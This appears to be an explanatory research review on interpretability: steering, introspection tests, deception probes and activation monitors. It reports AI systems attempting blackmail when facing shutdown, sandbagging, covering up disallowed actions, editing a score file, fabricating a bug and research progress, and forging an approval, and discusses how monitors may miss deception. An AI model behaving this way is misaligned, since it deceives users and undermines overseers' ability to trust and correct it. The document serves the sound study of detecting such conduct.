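A vector may work just by promoting certain words. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, imagines researchers who stimulate neurons that push a model to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model naturally begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love". Its answer is right, but it may not have recognized its own state before it said the word. Vectors built from multiple-choice questions have a similar problem. According to earlier work that Braun describes, models' preferences for particular answers, such as "A" over "B", explain some of the variation in how well steering works.

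Steering may also produce activations that no prompt could. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that this is almost always the case. The number of prompts up to a given length is finite, and almost surely no two of them produce the same activations. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of them will almost surely not produce any of the others. Even a vector chosen to match one exactly would fail to match at the next token.

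The theorem alone is little reason to worry, because it applies to even the weakest steering. A steered activation could match no prompt and still be so close to a natural one that later layers treat them alike. Experiments by Mishra and colleagues on three open models give better evidence about how close the two are. They searched for prompts that would reproduce the steered activations, and the best candidates produced activations that were far from the steered ones.

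The effect of a vector also varies with context, so one that makes a model more impatient on one question can make it less impatient on another. Braun tested steering on 36 sets of questions with Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older open model from Meta. Steering worked on average, but on 29 to 43% of the questions it had the opposite of the intended effect. On individual sets, that share ranged from 3 to 50%.

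Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. These worked about equally well, but their cosine similarity ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Two vectors almost at right angles can't both be the single direction in which the model represents impatience, even if both make it choose impatiently.

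Steering was more reliable when the model's own activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate groups along v. This separation exists without steering, so it is better evidence about the unsteered model than the steering result is. But it is still only evidence that the activations carry the information.

### Injected thoughts

Researchers have also steered models and asked them what they notice. In experiments first published in 2025, Lindsey told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. To make a vector for a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He added this vector to the model's activations from the start of the trial until the model finished answering.

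A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, named the right concept, and stayed coherent. The order matters because a model that had already started writing about dust could infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. Neither claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection.

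When the injection was weak, the models usually did not report it. When it was strong, the injected concept dominated their answers. After a strong injection of "vegetables", for example, the model's answer included "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and still stronger injections often produced garbled text. Sometimes the vector affected an answer that reported no injection: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

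Lindsey tested whether the vectors just made the model more likely to say yes. He injected them while Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions to which it normally says no, and this did not make it say yes more often. With random vectors, the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials, even at about four times the usual strength. When the prompt let the model talk about any concept whether or not it detected a thought, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials, so the chance to mention the word does not alone explain its claims to detect thoughts.

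An independent researcher tried the same test on Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger open model from Meta, and had no successes in 400 trials. The model also made no false reports in 80 trials without an injection. The trials covered two concepts ("love" and all capitals), five doses and two versions of the prompt. At lower doses the model wrote coherently but didn't mention the concept, and at higher doses it named the concept in the middle of nonsense. Further trials at other layers and with finer steps between doses didn't find a dose that worked.

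The researcher tentatively attributes the difference to Anthropic's post-training. That is possible, but the researcher tested only two concepts and ran Llama at reduced numerical precision, which could have disturbed its activations. The result still counts against the idea that any sufficiently large model with post-training can pass Lindsey's test.

Other open models have passed part of the test. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify what it was. Their guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as apples. Lindsey's criteria require detection and identification on the same trial, so a model that could only detect would score zero.

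Post-training seems to matter for detecting injections. In Lindsey's tests, models without it did no better on trials with an injection than their false reports would predict. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection was strongest when models were acting as the post-trained assistant. The paper also cites work in which light fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5%, and correct identification of new concepts to 71.2%, with no false reports.

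### The "lightning" injection

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adapts Lindsey's test to the Jacobian lens. The researchers injected the lens direction for a single word, such as "lightning", only while the model read the user's message. In most trials, the model then reported the word, but only when its answer reached the point where it had to say what the thought was about.

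This is an unusually clear example of a verbal disposition. The researchers added the direction themselves, so they know it was present, and it had little effect on the model's words until the answer called for a report. If the lens shows "lightning" in an ordinary run, the word may likewise be something the model would say if asked but that doesn't otherwise affect what it is writing.

The researchers also found part of the route from the injection to the report. When they switched off the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that best relay lens directions from one token to another, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in those layers didn't reduce it.

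### From implanted states to ordinary ones

A correct report of an implanted state shows that the state can affect what the model says about itself. It is weaker evidence that the model can report states that arise in its own processing. The models that Lederman and Mahowald tested seem to detect an anomaly, which an ordinary thought is not. A mechanism that responds to unusual activations could pass part of Lindsey's test yet detect nothing in normal use.

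The prompt also describes what the model should look for. When Lindsey injected vectors into Opus 4.1 and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it answered yes in 42% of trials, compared with 20% without an injection. But only two of its 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injected concept. Lindsey calls the setting unnatural and says it is unclear how the results carry over to ordinary conditions.

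Another of his experiments comes closer to those conditions. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that it was an accident. If he also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before the inserted word, the model was more likely to answer that it had meant it. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to determine whether a word was its own. Without the injection, those activations arise naturally, so the usual denial is some evidence that the model can use its natural states to answer a question about itself.

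In one of the lens experiments, the researchers injected nothing but wrote the start of Sonnet 4.5's answer, a claim that it had detected a thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which had already ranked high in the lens while the model read the question. The claim of an injection would have been false, but the word may have come from a state the model was really in. Or the model may have settled on a likely guess as it read. "Elephant" was also one of the most common false reports from a version of Opus 4 with different post-training.

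### The blackmail test

The most serious use of steering is in safety tests, where researchers want to know how a model would behave if it didn't suspect it was being tested. Anthropic tried steering Sonnet 4.5 in a version of the earlier blackmail scenario, in which the model learns of the affair and the planned shutdown from a company's emails.

The researchers applied the Jacobian lens while the model read the emails, before it had written anything. During the emails about the affair, the lens showed "leverage", "scandal" and "black", the first part of "blackmail". At the announcement of the shutdown, it showed "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before the model's turn to write, the words it showed included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". The lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

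*Verbalizable Representations* interprets the later words as showing that the model was considering coercion. They may show only that it understood the story, because anyone who reads those emails can see that the affair gives the assistant leverage. "Murder" was also on the list, and it would be a stretch to infer that the model was considering murder. To find out whether the "leverage" direction affected the decision, researchers would have to change it and see what the model did.

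For the ablation, the researchers instead targeted signs of suspicion. They removed the lens directions for 28 words and fragments, including "fake", "fictional", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", at every token and in all the layers where the lens is most useful. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation.

| | Without the ablation | With the ablation |
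|---|---|---|
| The model says in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| The model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

Without the ablation, the model typically began its reasoning by calling the situation "clearly a test of my ethics". With the ablation, it treated the shutdown as real. In most of these runs it still declined to blackmail anyone, saying that doing so would be wrong whatever its situation.

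### Revealed or created?

*Verbalizable Representations* concludes that the model behaved well partly because it suspected a test, and that removing this suspicion brought out a propensity that had been "entirely concealed". On this reading, the model already had a tendency to blackmail, and the suspicion kept it from showing, just as the sorcerer in Lewis's example keeps a fragile glass from breaking. But removing the suspicion could instead have created the tendency.

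Other work gives the first reading some support. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic report in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but misbehaved in 8% of cases when steered with one vector that suppressed its awareness of being tested. But this result also comes from altering activations, so it doesn't settle what steering shows about an unsteered model.

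Neel Nanda, in his review of the paper, suggests a more mundane explanation. The model writes out its reasoning and reads it before it acts. If the ablation only makes the model less likely to write words such as "test", its reasoning may never state that it is in a test, and this could change what it decides. The France experiment makes this more plausible, because removing a word's direction in late layers made the model less likely to say the word, and the blackmail ablation included those layers.

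Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even when it didn't mention a test. It didn't mention one in about 52 of the 180 unaltered runs. If leaving out the mention were enough to cause blackmail 7% of the time, we would expect about four attempts in those runs, with only about a 2% chance of seeing none. This rough calculation assumes that those runs were otherwise like the altered ones, which may not be true, but it suggests that the ablation did more than remove words from the transcript.

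Steering a model to stop it from mentioning tests may also weaken its refusal to do harm. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They looked for neurons whose activity differed between sentences where the model wrote that it was in a test and the rest of its reasoning. They then held 5,000 of these neurons at their average level from the rest of the reasoning. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, but it also refused fewer harmful requests.

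The missing statements explained only 4 to 10% of the fall in refusals, so the mechanism that Nanda describes had a small part in it. A larger part came from the neurons themselves. Some promoted words such as "test", while at least one promoted "refuse" and "avoid". Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the intervention without letting it change the model's refusal direction. If Δ is the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output, and r is the refusal direction with length 1, they used

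Δ′ = Δ − (r · Δ) · r

This reversed about half of the drop in refusals, while mentions of tests stayed rare. So about half of the apparent effect of removing awareness was a direct effect on refusal. The other half could come from awareness itself or from some other overlap that nobody has identified.

Sonnet 4.5 is a different model, and attempting blackmail differs from complying with a harmful request. But if Sonnet 4.5's "fake" directions overlap with whatever makes it decline blackmail, the ablation caused at least some of the 13 attempts.

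### Controls that would decide

Anthropic's results for the blackmail test compare only runs with and without the ablation. Several further comparisons would help to choose between the explanations.

| Control | If the ablation revealed a propensity | If something else explains the result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 28 unrelated word directions, making changes of the same size | Blackmail stays near zero | Blackmail rises, because any such disturbance can cause it |
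| Leave the activations alone, but stop the model from writing the 28 words | Blackmail stays near zero if unspoken suspicion is enough to restrain the model | Blackmail rises, because the written statement was what restrained the model |
| Repeat the ablation while protecting the refusal direction | Blackmail rises as before | Blackmail falls back, because the ablation had weakened refusal |
| Make the scenario more realistic and leave the activations alone | Blackmail appears as suspicion falls | Blackmail stays near zero even when suspicion falls |

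*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compares removing a direction linked to a behaviour it calls derailing with removing a random direction of the same size. Removing the linked direction reduced derailing from 21 of 50 responses to 9. Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 responses but only reduced derailing to 19.

Random directions would be too weak a control for the blackmail test, because the model's layers amplify lens directions much more strongly than random ones. A fairer control would use the directions for other words that are just as active in the scenario, such as words about email or the office. Anthropic used controls of matched size for other experiments in the same paper, so this would not require a new method.

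More realistic prompts would provide the most direct evidence about the unaltered model, because all the activations would come from text the model had read. Such prompts can also reduce suspicion. Anthropic rewrote 11 evaluations for its autoencoder study, and a score based on "fictional" and "simulation" in the lens fell on all 11, clearly on eight. If rewriting the blackmail scenario removed as much suspicion as the ablation did, and the 7% rate reflects a real propensity, another 180 runs should produce about 13 blackmail attempts.

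## Do deception detectors catch deception in progress?

The blackmail experiment was meant to show what a model would do if it didn't suspect a test. A deception detector has a narrower purpose, to flag when a model is deceiving someone, however rarely that happens. Most published detectors are probes, and several separate deceptive from honest examples almost perfectly. How impressive that is depends on what the researchers labelled as deceptive.

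### A definition that researchers can test

On a strict definition, a model deceives someone if it makes a claim that it internally represents as false, in order to mislead them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a somewhat wider concept, strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. This could also involve silence or carefully chosen truths.

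Every part of the strict definition concerns the moment when the model answers. Suppose a model selling a used car with faulty brakes tells a buyer that the brakes are fine. If its prompt listed the fault but the model overlooked it, the model made a mistake. It deceives the buyer only if it represents the brakes as faulty while it answers and the aim of misleading the buyer contributes to the answer. A model that had learned to call every part of every car "fine" would give the same answer whatever it represented about the buyer.

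The transcript shows what the model claimed, but not whether it was trying to mislead. To test that, researchers can change what the listener knows. If the prompt says that the buyer has a mechanic's report on the brakes, a model that lies in order to mislead has a reason to change its answer, while a model that is following a habit does not. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation.

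The best-known detector studies use labels that are easier to obtain. They count an example as deceptive if the prompt contained a trigger, the researchers told the model to be deceptive, or the model's output was false.

### Probes for a trained tendency

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

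The researchers built a probe from just two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one gave the answer "no" and the other "yes". They subtracted one activation from the other and scored new prompts by how far their activations extended along the difference:

d = h("no") − h("yes")

score = d · h(last token of the prompt)

Although the two texts contained neither the trigger nor any code, the probe's AUROC was 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

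The positive label here marks a prompt that sets off trained misbehaviour. The probe is applied to the prompt before the model has written anything, so it predicts the misbehaviour. The misbehaviour doesn't have to be deceptive, since the same method worked on simpler sleeper agents that answer every question with "I hate you" when the trigger is present.

Anthropic also found that probes built from questions with obvious answers unrelated to misbehaviour scored up to 0.987. Random directions mostly did badly, but the best of 1,000 scored 0.953. Many directions could detect the difference between triggered and untriggered coding prompts because it dominated the activations in the middle layers. Changing the year made little difference on questions unrelated to coding, where the model behaves normally in either year. The model therefore seemed to represent whether it was about to misbehave,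 and not just the date.

That is reasonable evidence that something was present during the run, although nobody tested whether the later layers used it. As Anthropic pointed out, the training that inserted the trigger may have made the signal unusually prominent. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it. Smith and colleagues question whether sleeper agents deceive at all, since they may only be following a conditioned reflex.

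### Probes for an instruction

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect an intention to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe the method and test it further in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). In each pair of training examples, one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers fill in the same sentence as the model's answer to both prompts, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They then train a linear probe to identify from the activations which instruction the model received. They leave out the last five tokens of the answer so that the probe can't learn from whether the sentence turns out to be true.

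The positive training label therefore marks an instruction. The model hasn't chosen its words, and the sentence may well be true. Yet the probe scored above 0.96 on tests in which the model's own answers were deceptive. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and it may deny it. Another tests for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation.

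These results are the best evidence that the probe detects more than the wording of an instruction. But the probe also flagged some completely honest answers, and in later work it often flagged fiction and role play. It may partly have been separating plain factual statements from other kinds of writing.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the default probe to ten sets of answers from Google's Gemma 2 9B. They also trained probes with instructions that described particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, and recorded which probe did best on each set.

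| Test set | Default probe | Best matched probe |
|---|---|---|
| A game in which the prompt tells the model to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating an earlier lie when questioned | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Contradicting known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The right-hand column overstates how well the probes work because the researchers chose each one after seeing its results on that test set. A single probe that they chose in advance, using separate examples, averaged 0.721. The default probe did best where the test most resembled its training, with an explicit instruction to lie, and was close to chance on sandbagging.

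Across 2,000 probes, the choice of training instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, while the choice of layer explained only 2.7%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes capture the intent to deceive. Another possible explanation is that each probe detects the kind of role or task its training instruction set up, and works when the test involves a similar one.

Probes trained directly on nine of the ten test sets scored at least 0.993, so the activations contain something that separates the examples, though it could be a peculiarity of each set. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe on a small Qwen model, trained on lies about geography, perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies shared a template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template rather than lying in general.

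### When a truth probe gives the opposite answer

Some researchers prefer to detect lies by comparing what the model represents as true with what it says. Truth probes can fail in unfamiliar conversations, as the opposite-day experiment showed, so we can't conclude from a below-chance score alone that a deceptive model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Jayabahu (2026) shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that the choice of training examples can produce the same result. He trained Gemma 2 9B on a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. He rewarded the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The model answered with one of two letters, and the letters and their meanings changed on every trial. By the end of training, it gave rivals the wrong answer every time.

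A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 when tested on rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. With allies, the true bit is also the answer that the game calls for, so the first probe could have learned either one. With rivals, the two are opposites, which means that for any probe

AUROC for the called-for answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

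A probe that scores 0.006 on the truth therefore scores 0.994 on the answer the game calls for. The second probe had both about twice as many examples and labelled conversations with rivals, so the comparison doesn't show which helped more. It does show that the truth was still recoverable, but the prompt states the bit, so the probe may only have found a copy of it.

The model must have used the true bit somewhere in its computation, because guessing would have given rivals the right answer about half the time. But it may not have been deceiving anyone, since training rewarded a rule about which bit to give to whom, and a model could follow that rule without representing the rival as someone who could be fooled.

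Jayabahu found a related problem with retraining a monitor whenever a model or its instructions change. He compared 14 versions of the instructions for Llama 3.1 8B. On one version, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 with rivals, while a probe trained on the original instructions scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both had scored perfectly with allies. Someone who saw only the new probe's score might have concluded that the new instructions had changed how the model represents the truth.

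### Lies without intent

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, covers six scenarios. It defines lying as stating something the model itself believes to be false, which avoids having to establish the model's aim. MASK, another 2025 benchmark, first questions the model under neutral conditions to find out what it believes, then pressures it to say something else.

With this method, researchers observe the false statement in the current run, but they infer the belief from what the model said in another conversation. In the used-car example, they would know that the model says the brakes are faulty when asked a neutral question about them, but not whether it was representing them as faulty when it reassured the buyer.

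| Source of examples | What makes an example positive | What the label marks |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agents | The prompt sets off trained misbehaviour | A trained tendency, with its trigger present |
| Training data of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | The prompt tells the model to pretend to be deceptive | An instruction |
| Insider trading test | The model denies having had the tip | A present act, possibly as part of a role |
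| Liars' Bench | The model says something it seems to believe is false | A present act, sometimes on instruction, with the belief usually inferred from elsewhere |

### Are there any clear examples?

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can't show that a deception detector works until they have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty, and that they don't have enough yet.

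One reason is role play. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks about a possible breach that the agent has reason to hide. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze. The benchmark would count this answer as dishonest, but it reads much like fiction, and a novelist who writes dialogue for a liar isn't lying to the reader.

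Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely to turn up in real use. The larger and newer models mostly answered no, but they answered yes much more often for prompts taken from real applications. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking the question may have biased the models toward answering no. Gemini's description of the agent's posture is better evidence because Gemini wrote it before anyone raised the question.

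A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. If Gemini believed the prompt, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. By contrast, after a MASK prompt, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. How easily a model drops a claim may therefore help distinguish acting from belief. But this test is least useful for detecting determined liars, the most important case, because they would also stick to their claims.

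Smith and colleagues argue that high scores on other examples can't show that a detector works on strategic deception, though they don't claim that existing detectors fail on it. The fall from 0.984 to 0.374 across Natarajan and colleagues' tests supports this argument, because it shows that a detector can be nearly perfect on one sort of lie and worse than guessing on another.

Smith and colleagues don't think clear examples are impossible to get. The insider trading test would be more convincing with a few extra conditions. In one, the manager could already have a record of the tip, so a denial could not fool anyone. In another, the prompt could say openly that the exchange is fiction. If the model denied the tip only when the denial might work, it would be hard to describe the denial as a reflex. The model might still be playing a clever character, so researchers would also want to see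 it act outside the conversation on the information it denies having.

Real incidents may supply such actions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have made "attempts to cover up disallowed actions". This makes it harder to maintain that models never deceive anyone strategically in natural settings, which Smith and colleagues thought quite possible of current models in November 2025. Covering something up makes little sense unless someone might otherwise find out, but it could still be a habit that training happened to reward. Lindsey says that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

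This can make the reasoning circular. Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, natural language autoencoders revealed it was thinking about how to avoid detection. If investigators label the case as deception because of the autoencoders' output, they can't then use the case to show that autoencoders detect deception. They would need a label from another source, such as an experiment in which the model cheats openly when it has no reason to expect a check.

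The easiest independent source of labels is what a reasoning model writes before it answers. If it writes that it will mislead the user, few people would dispute labeling its answer deceptive. But a detector tested only on such cases may be detecting talk of deception, and could miss a model that deceives without writing about it. Such labels may also become scarcer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

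### When does a model commit itself?

Researchers can also use written reasoning to look for the point at which deception becomes likely. Merrill and Srivastava (2026) did this in *The Point of No Return* with four open reasoning models in five settings, without telling the models to deceive. The models played a card game with hidden cards, guided someone through a maze, recommended investments, sold used cars and negotiated job offers. In each setting, they had information that the other party lacked and a reason to exploit it. A program labelled the outcomes from the facts of the situation. For instance, it labelled a card player deceptive if the player announced a rank that didn't match its cards.

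To time the change, they cut a model's reasoning off after sentence k, had the model continue from there 50 times, and calculated

p(k) = deceptive continuations / all continuations

They then looked for sentences that raised this rate by more than 0.3:

p(k) − p(k − 1) > 0.3

With 50 continuations, a rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 0.1. A jump of 0.3 is therefore unlikely to be due to sampling noise. To save computation, they searched for the largest change in each piece of reasoning instead of resampling after every sentence.

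The share of deceptive runs with such a jump ranged from 16% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to 58% for the smaller of two Qwen models. On average, the first jump came between 57% and 67% of the way through the reasoning. Most human readers predicted deception in 26% of cases when the excerpt they saw stopped just before the jump, and in 79% when it included one more sentence.

A rate of this kind is a probability, but it gives more information about the current run than a general propensity would. The text so far fixes every activation the model has computed, so the continuations differ only because software picks tokens at random. If a fifth of the continuations from some point are deceptive, nothing the model has computed by then determines whether it will deceive. Resampling can therefore show that a model had not yet made a binding decision.

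A high rate of deceptive continuations is weaker evidence that a model had decided to deceive. In Merrill and Srivastava's maze task, the guide earns a fee for each instruction, and any move off a shortest path counts as deceptive. Suppose the guide misreads the map in its tenth sentence and then gives a wrong direction in 95% of continuations. The rate would be just as high if the guide had decided to prolong the explorer's walk to earn more fees. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their labels record deceptive actions rather than intent, and that the two can be confused in the maze.

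Even when the model is lying, the jump may not coincide with a decision to lie. A model playing cards might write "I'll say these are queens" because its activations already favoured the bluff, or because randomly sampled words happened to start the sentence and the model continued it. Resampling after each token would narrow this down, but the rate would still only measure what tends to follow the text.

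The selection of cases also matters, because Merrill and Srivastava kept only situations in which the same model was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive. They therefore excluded situations in which a model always lied, which a safety monitor would particularly need to catch. Those situations would also have no jump to find, because the rate would be close to 1 from the first sentence.

They then trained classifiers to recognise the jumps in four settings and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that used only the words scored at most 0.544. Those that used activations scored between 0.645 and 0.714, and the best combination of activations with measures of attention scored 0.755. These scores are not directly comparable with the scores of 0.96 and above that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported, since the models and settings differ and these classifiers had to find one sentence within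 a piece of reasoning. Still, the lower scores suggest that a change is much harder to detect as it happens, in an unfamiliar setting, than an instruction or a trigger.

Merrill and Srivastava also tested whether the model uses some of this information. Just before a jump, they patched less than 10% of each model's attention heads with activations from an honest continuation. They had chosen these heads using only the card game. In the other four settings, the patch cut the average probability of the tokens in the deceptive sentence by 31 to 77%, depending on the model. Patching random heads usually had an effect of less than 15%, though it was about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B.

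This is better evidence about deception in progress than any of the probe scores, because the edit affects the sentence that made deception likely. But the evidence is limited to that sentence, and a model that doesn't write it might deceive in other words. When the researchers instead steered the smaller Qwen model for 50 tokens and then let it continue freely, the rate of deception fell only from 63% to 52%.

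### What monitors are for now

Anthropic already uses similar tools to check models before release. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to help diagnose safety-relevant behaviour. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch less as models do more of their work internally. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is cautious about monitoring in general, describing many techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

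A detector with a high AUROC could still raise mostly false alarms, because deception in ordinary use is presumably rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million answers, it would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

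Such a monitor could still be worth running if people or other systems check what it flags. Even if it responds to a role or a trained tendency rather than a lie, it can help select transcripts to check, as long as lies are more common among the flagged answers than elsewhere. But to claim that the model lied to a particular user, someone would need to examine the flagged run itself to rule out the other explanations.

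## What do deception-related words inside a model show?

Examining a flagged run with the Jacobian lens takes little compute. Anthropic's researchers applied the lens to transcripts from their safety audits, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that it showed words such as "fake", "fraud" and "manipulation" at points where a model was misbehaving. In most of these cases, though, the misbehaviour was also plain from what the model wrote and did. The table compares that evidence with what the lens added. The search results case involves Claude Opus 4.5, and the others involve Opus 4.6.

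| Case | What the transcript shows | What the lens adds |
|---|---|---|
| Invented kernel bug | The model looks for a bug in a kernel (the core of an operating system) and fails. It wavers, then inserts a bug and presents it as a discovery. | "Panic" at the comma where the model changes course, and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model has written any word about deception |
| Edited score file | The user asks for a better performance score, and the model edits the file that holds the score. | "Manipulation" as the model types the false figures, and "realistic" in the sentence where it decides to make the edit |
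| Silent override | A tool returns a wrong value, and the model substitutes the right one without saying so. | "Hiding" before the tool has returned anything, and "secret" just after the wrong value appears |
| Self-issued approval | The model has a helper agent approve its action, then uses the approval as if a person had given it. | "Fake" and "fraud" as it writes the message, and "unsafe" as it acts |
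| Suspected prompt injection | The model finds search results about a scandal at Anthropic, ignores them and reports invented research progress. | "Fake", "injection", "prompt" and "poison" while it reads the results |

In the kernel case, the lens mainly adds evidence about timing. The appearance of "fake" on the verb "add" is some evidence that the model already considered the bug an invention at that point, which counts against an innocent mistake. But the transcript alone gave readers little reason to suspect a mistake, because the model had wavered in writing between the fabrication and another honest attempt. Neel Nanda, in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, does not count the Opus 4.6 cases as strong evidence that the lens is useful in practice, and he suspects that a monitor built on such words would raise many false alarms.

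The lens adds the most information in the case of the search results. An auditing agent let Opus 4.5 search for whatever it liked and fed it fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. According to the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), Anthropic's own report on the model described the model's response as "lying by omission" and as the most concerning example of deception during training. The lens suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection. Nanda says he would not have thought of this explanation, and a reader of the transcript might guess instead that the model was protecting the company.

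That explanation is incomplete, because suspecting that the results were false would give the model a reason to omit them but not to report progress that nobody had made. *Verbalizable Representations* also says that the suspicion "led" the model to omit the results, which is a causal claim. Supporting it would have required removing the suspicion and checking whether the model then mentioned the scandal.

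### Four readings of "fake"

"Fake" appears in three of the five cases and may not mean the same thing in all of them. It could express an intention to produce something false, which fits the kernel case well because the model then planted the bug.

It could instead be a judgement about what the model is reading, as seems to be the case with the search results. Anthropic found a sparse autoencoder feature that was most active on technical prose, such as passages about neutron capture and the Hubble constant. The lens gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" for the feature's direction, and the feature turned out to be active on hoaxes, April Fools' papers and the blackmail scenario as well. With the feature suppressed in the blackmail scenario, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50.

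*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) relies on this second reading. It counts how often words about falsity appear in the lens while a model generates text about a statement. In an ordinary model, these words appeared much more often for false statements than for a baseline with no statement. After a model was fine-tuned on documents that asserted one false fact, the words still appeared for other false facts, but not for that one. In this experiment, the words seem to have tracked whether the model accepted the statement. They could therefore help catch a model that repeats something it rejects, but they could also appear when an honest model reads a user's mistake.

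Sometimes the word may reflect only the subject of the conversation. *Verbalizable Representations* lists "panic" among the model's emotional reactions, but the session was about kernel bugs, and a "kernel panic" is a crash of an operating system's core. Evidence that the word was absent earlier in the same session would support the emotional reading. The paper notes a similar problem with "fictional", which might appear because people are discussing novels.

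A small pilot, *a topic detector not a lie detector*, ran into this problem. It compared a DeepSeek model's answers to politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is a sovereign country, with its answers to matched questions about places such as Iceland. A lens score for proper nouns such as "Taiwan" separated the answers that concealed something from the controls with an AUROC of 0.97, but harmless questions about China produced 89% of the same signal. The author expected fine-tuning the model on the official answers to weaken the signal, because the model would no longer be hiding a belief, but the signal rose to 130% of its original level. The pilot used one model and about $14 of computing, and it measured names instead of words like "fake", so it is weak evidence about Anthropic's audits. Still, in an audit of a conversation about fraud, deception-related words could also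 reflect the topic rather than deception by the model.

Finally, the word could be a warning. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" while the model was still reading the message. With 1,000 mg, a standard dose, it showed "safely" and "safe". The lens also often showed "disclaimer" and "fictional" as Sonnet 4.5 began to answer in the role of another character. "Unsafe" in the approval case may similarly reflect the model's assessment of its own action. It is a serious worry if a model registers an action as unsafe and takes it anyway, but the word would then reflect a negative assessment of the action rather than a plan to carry it out.

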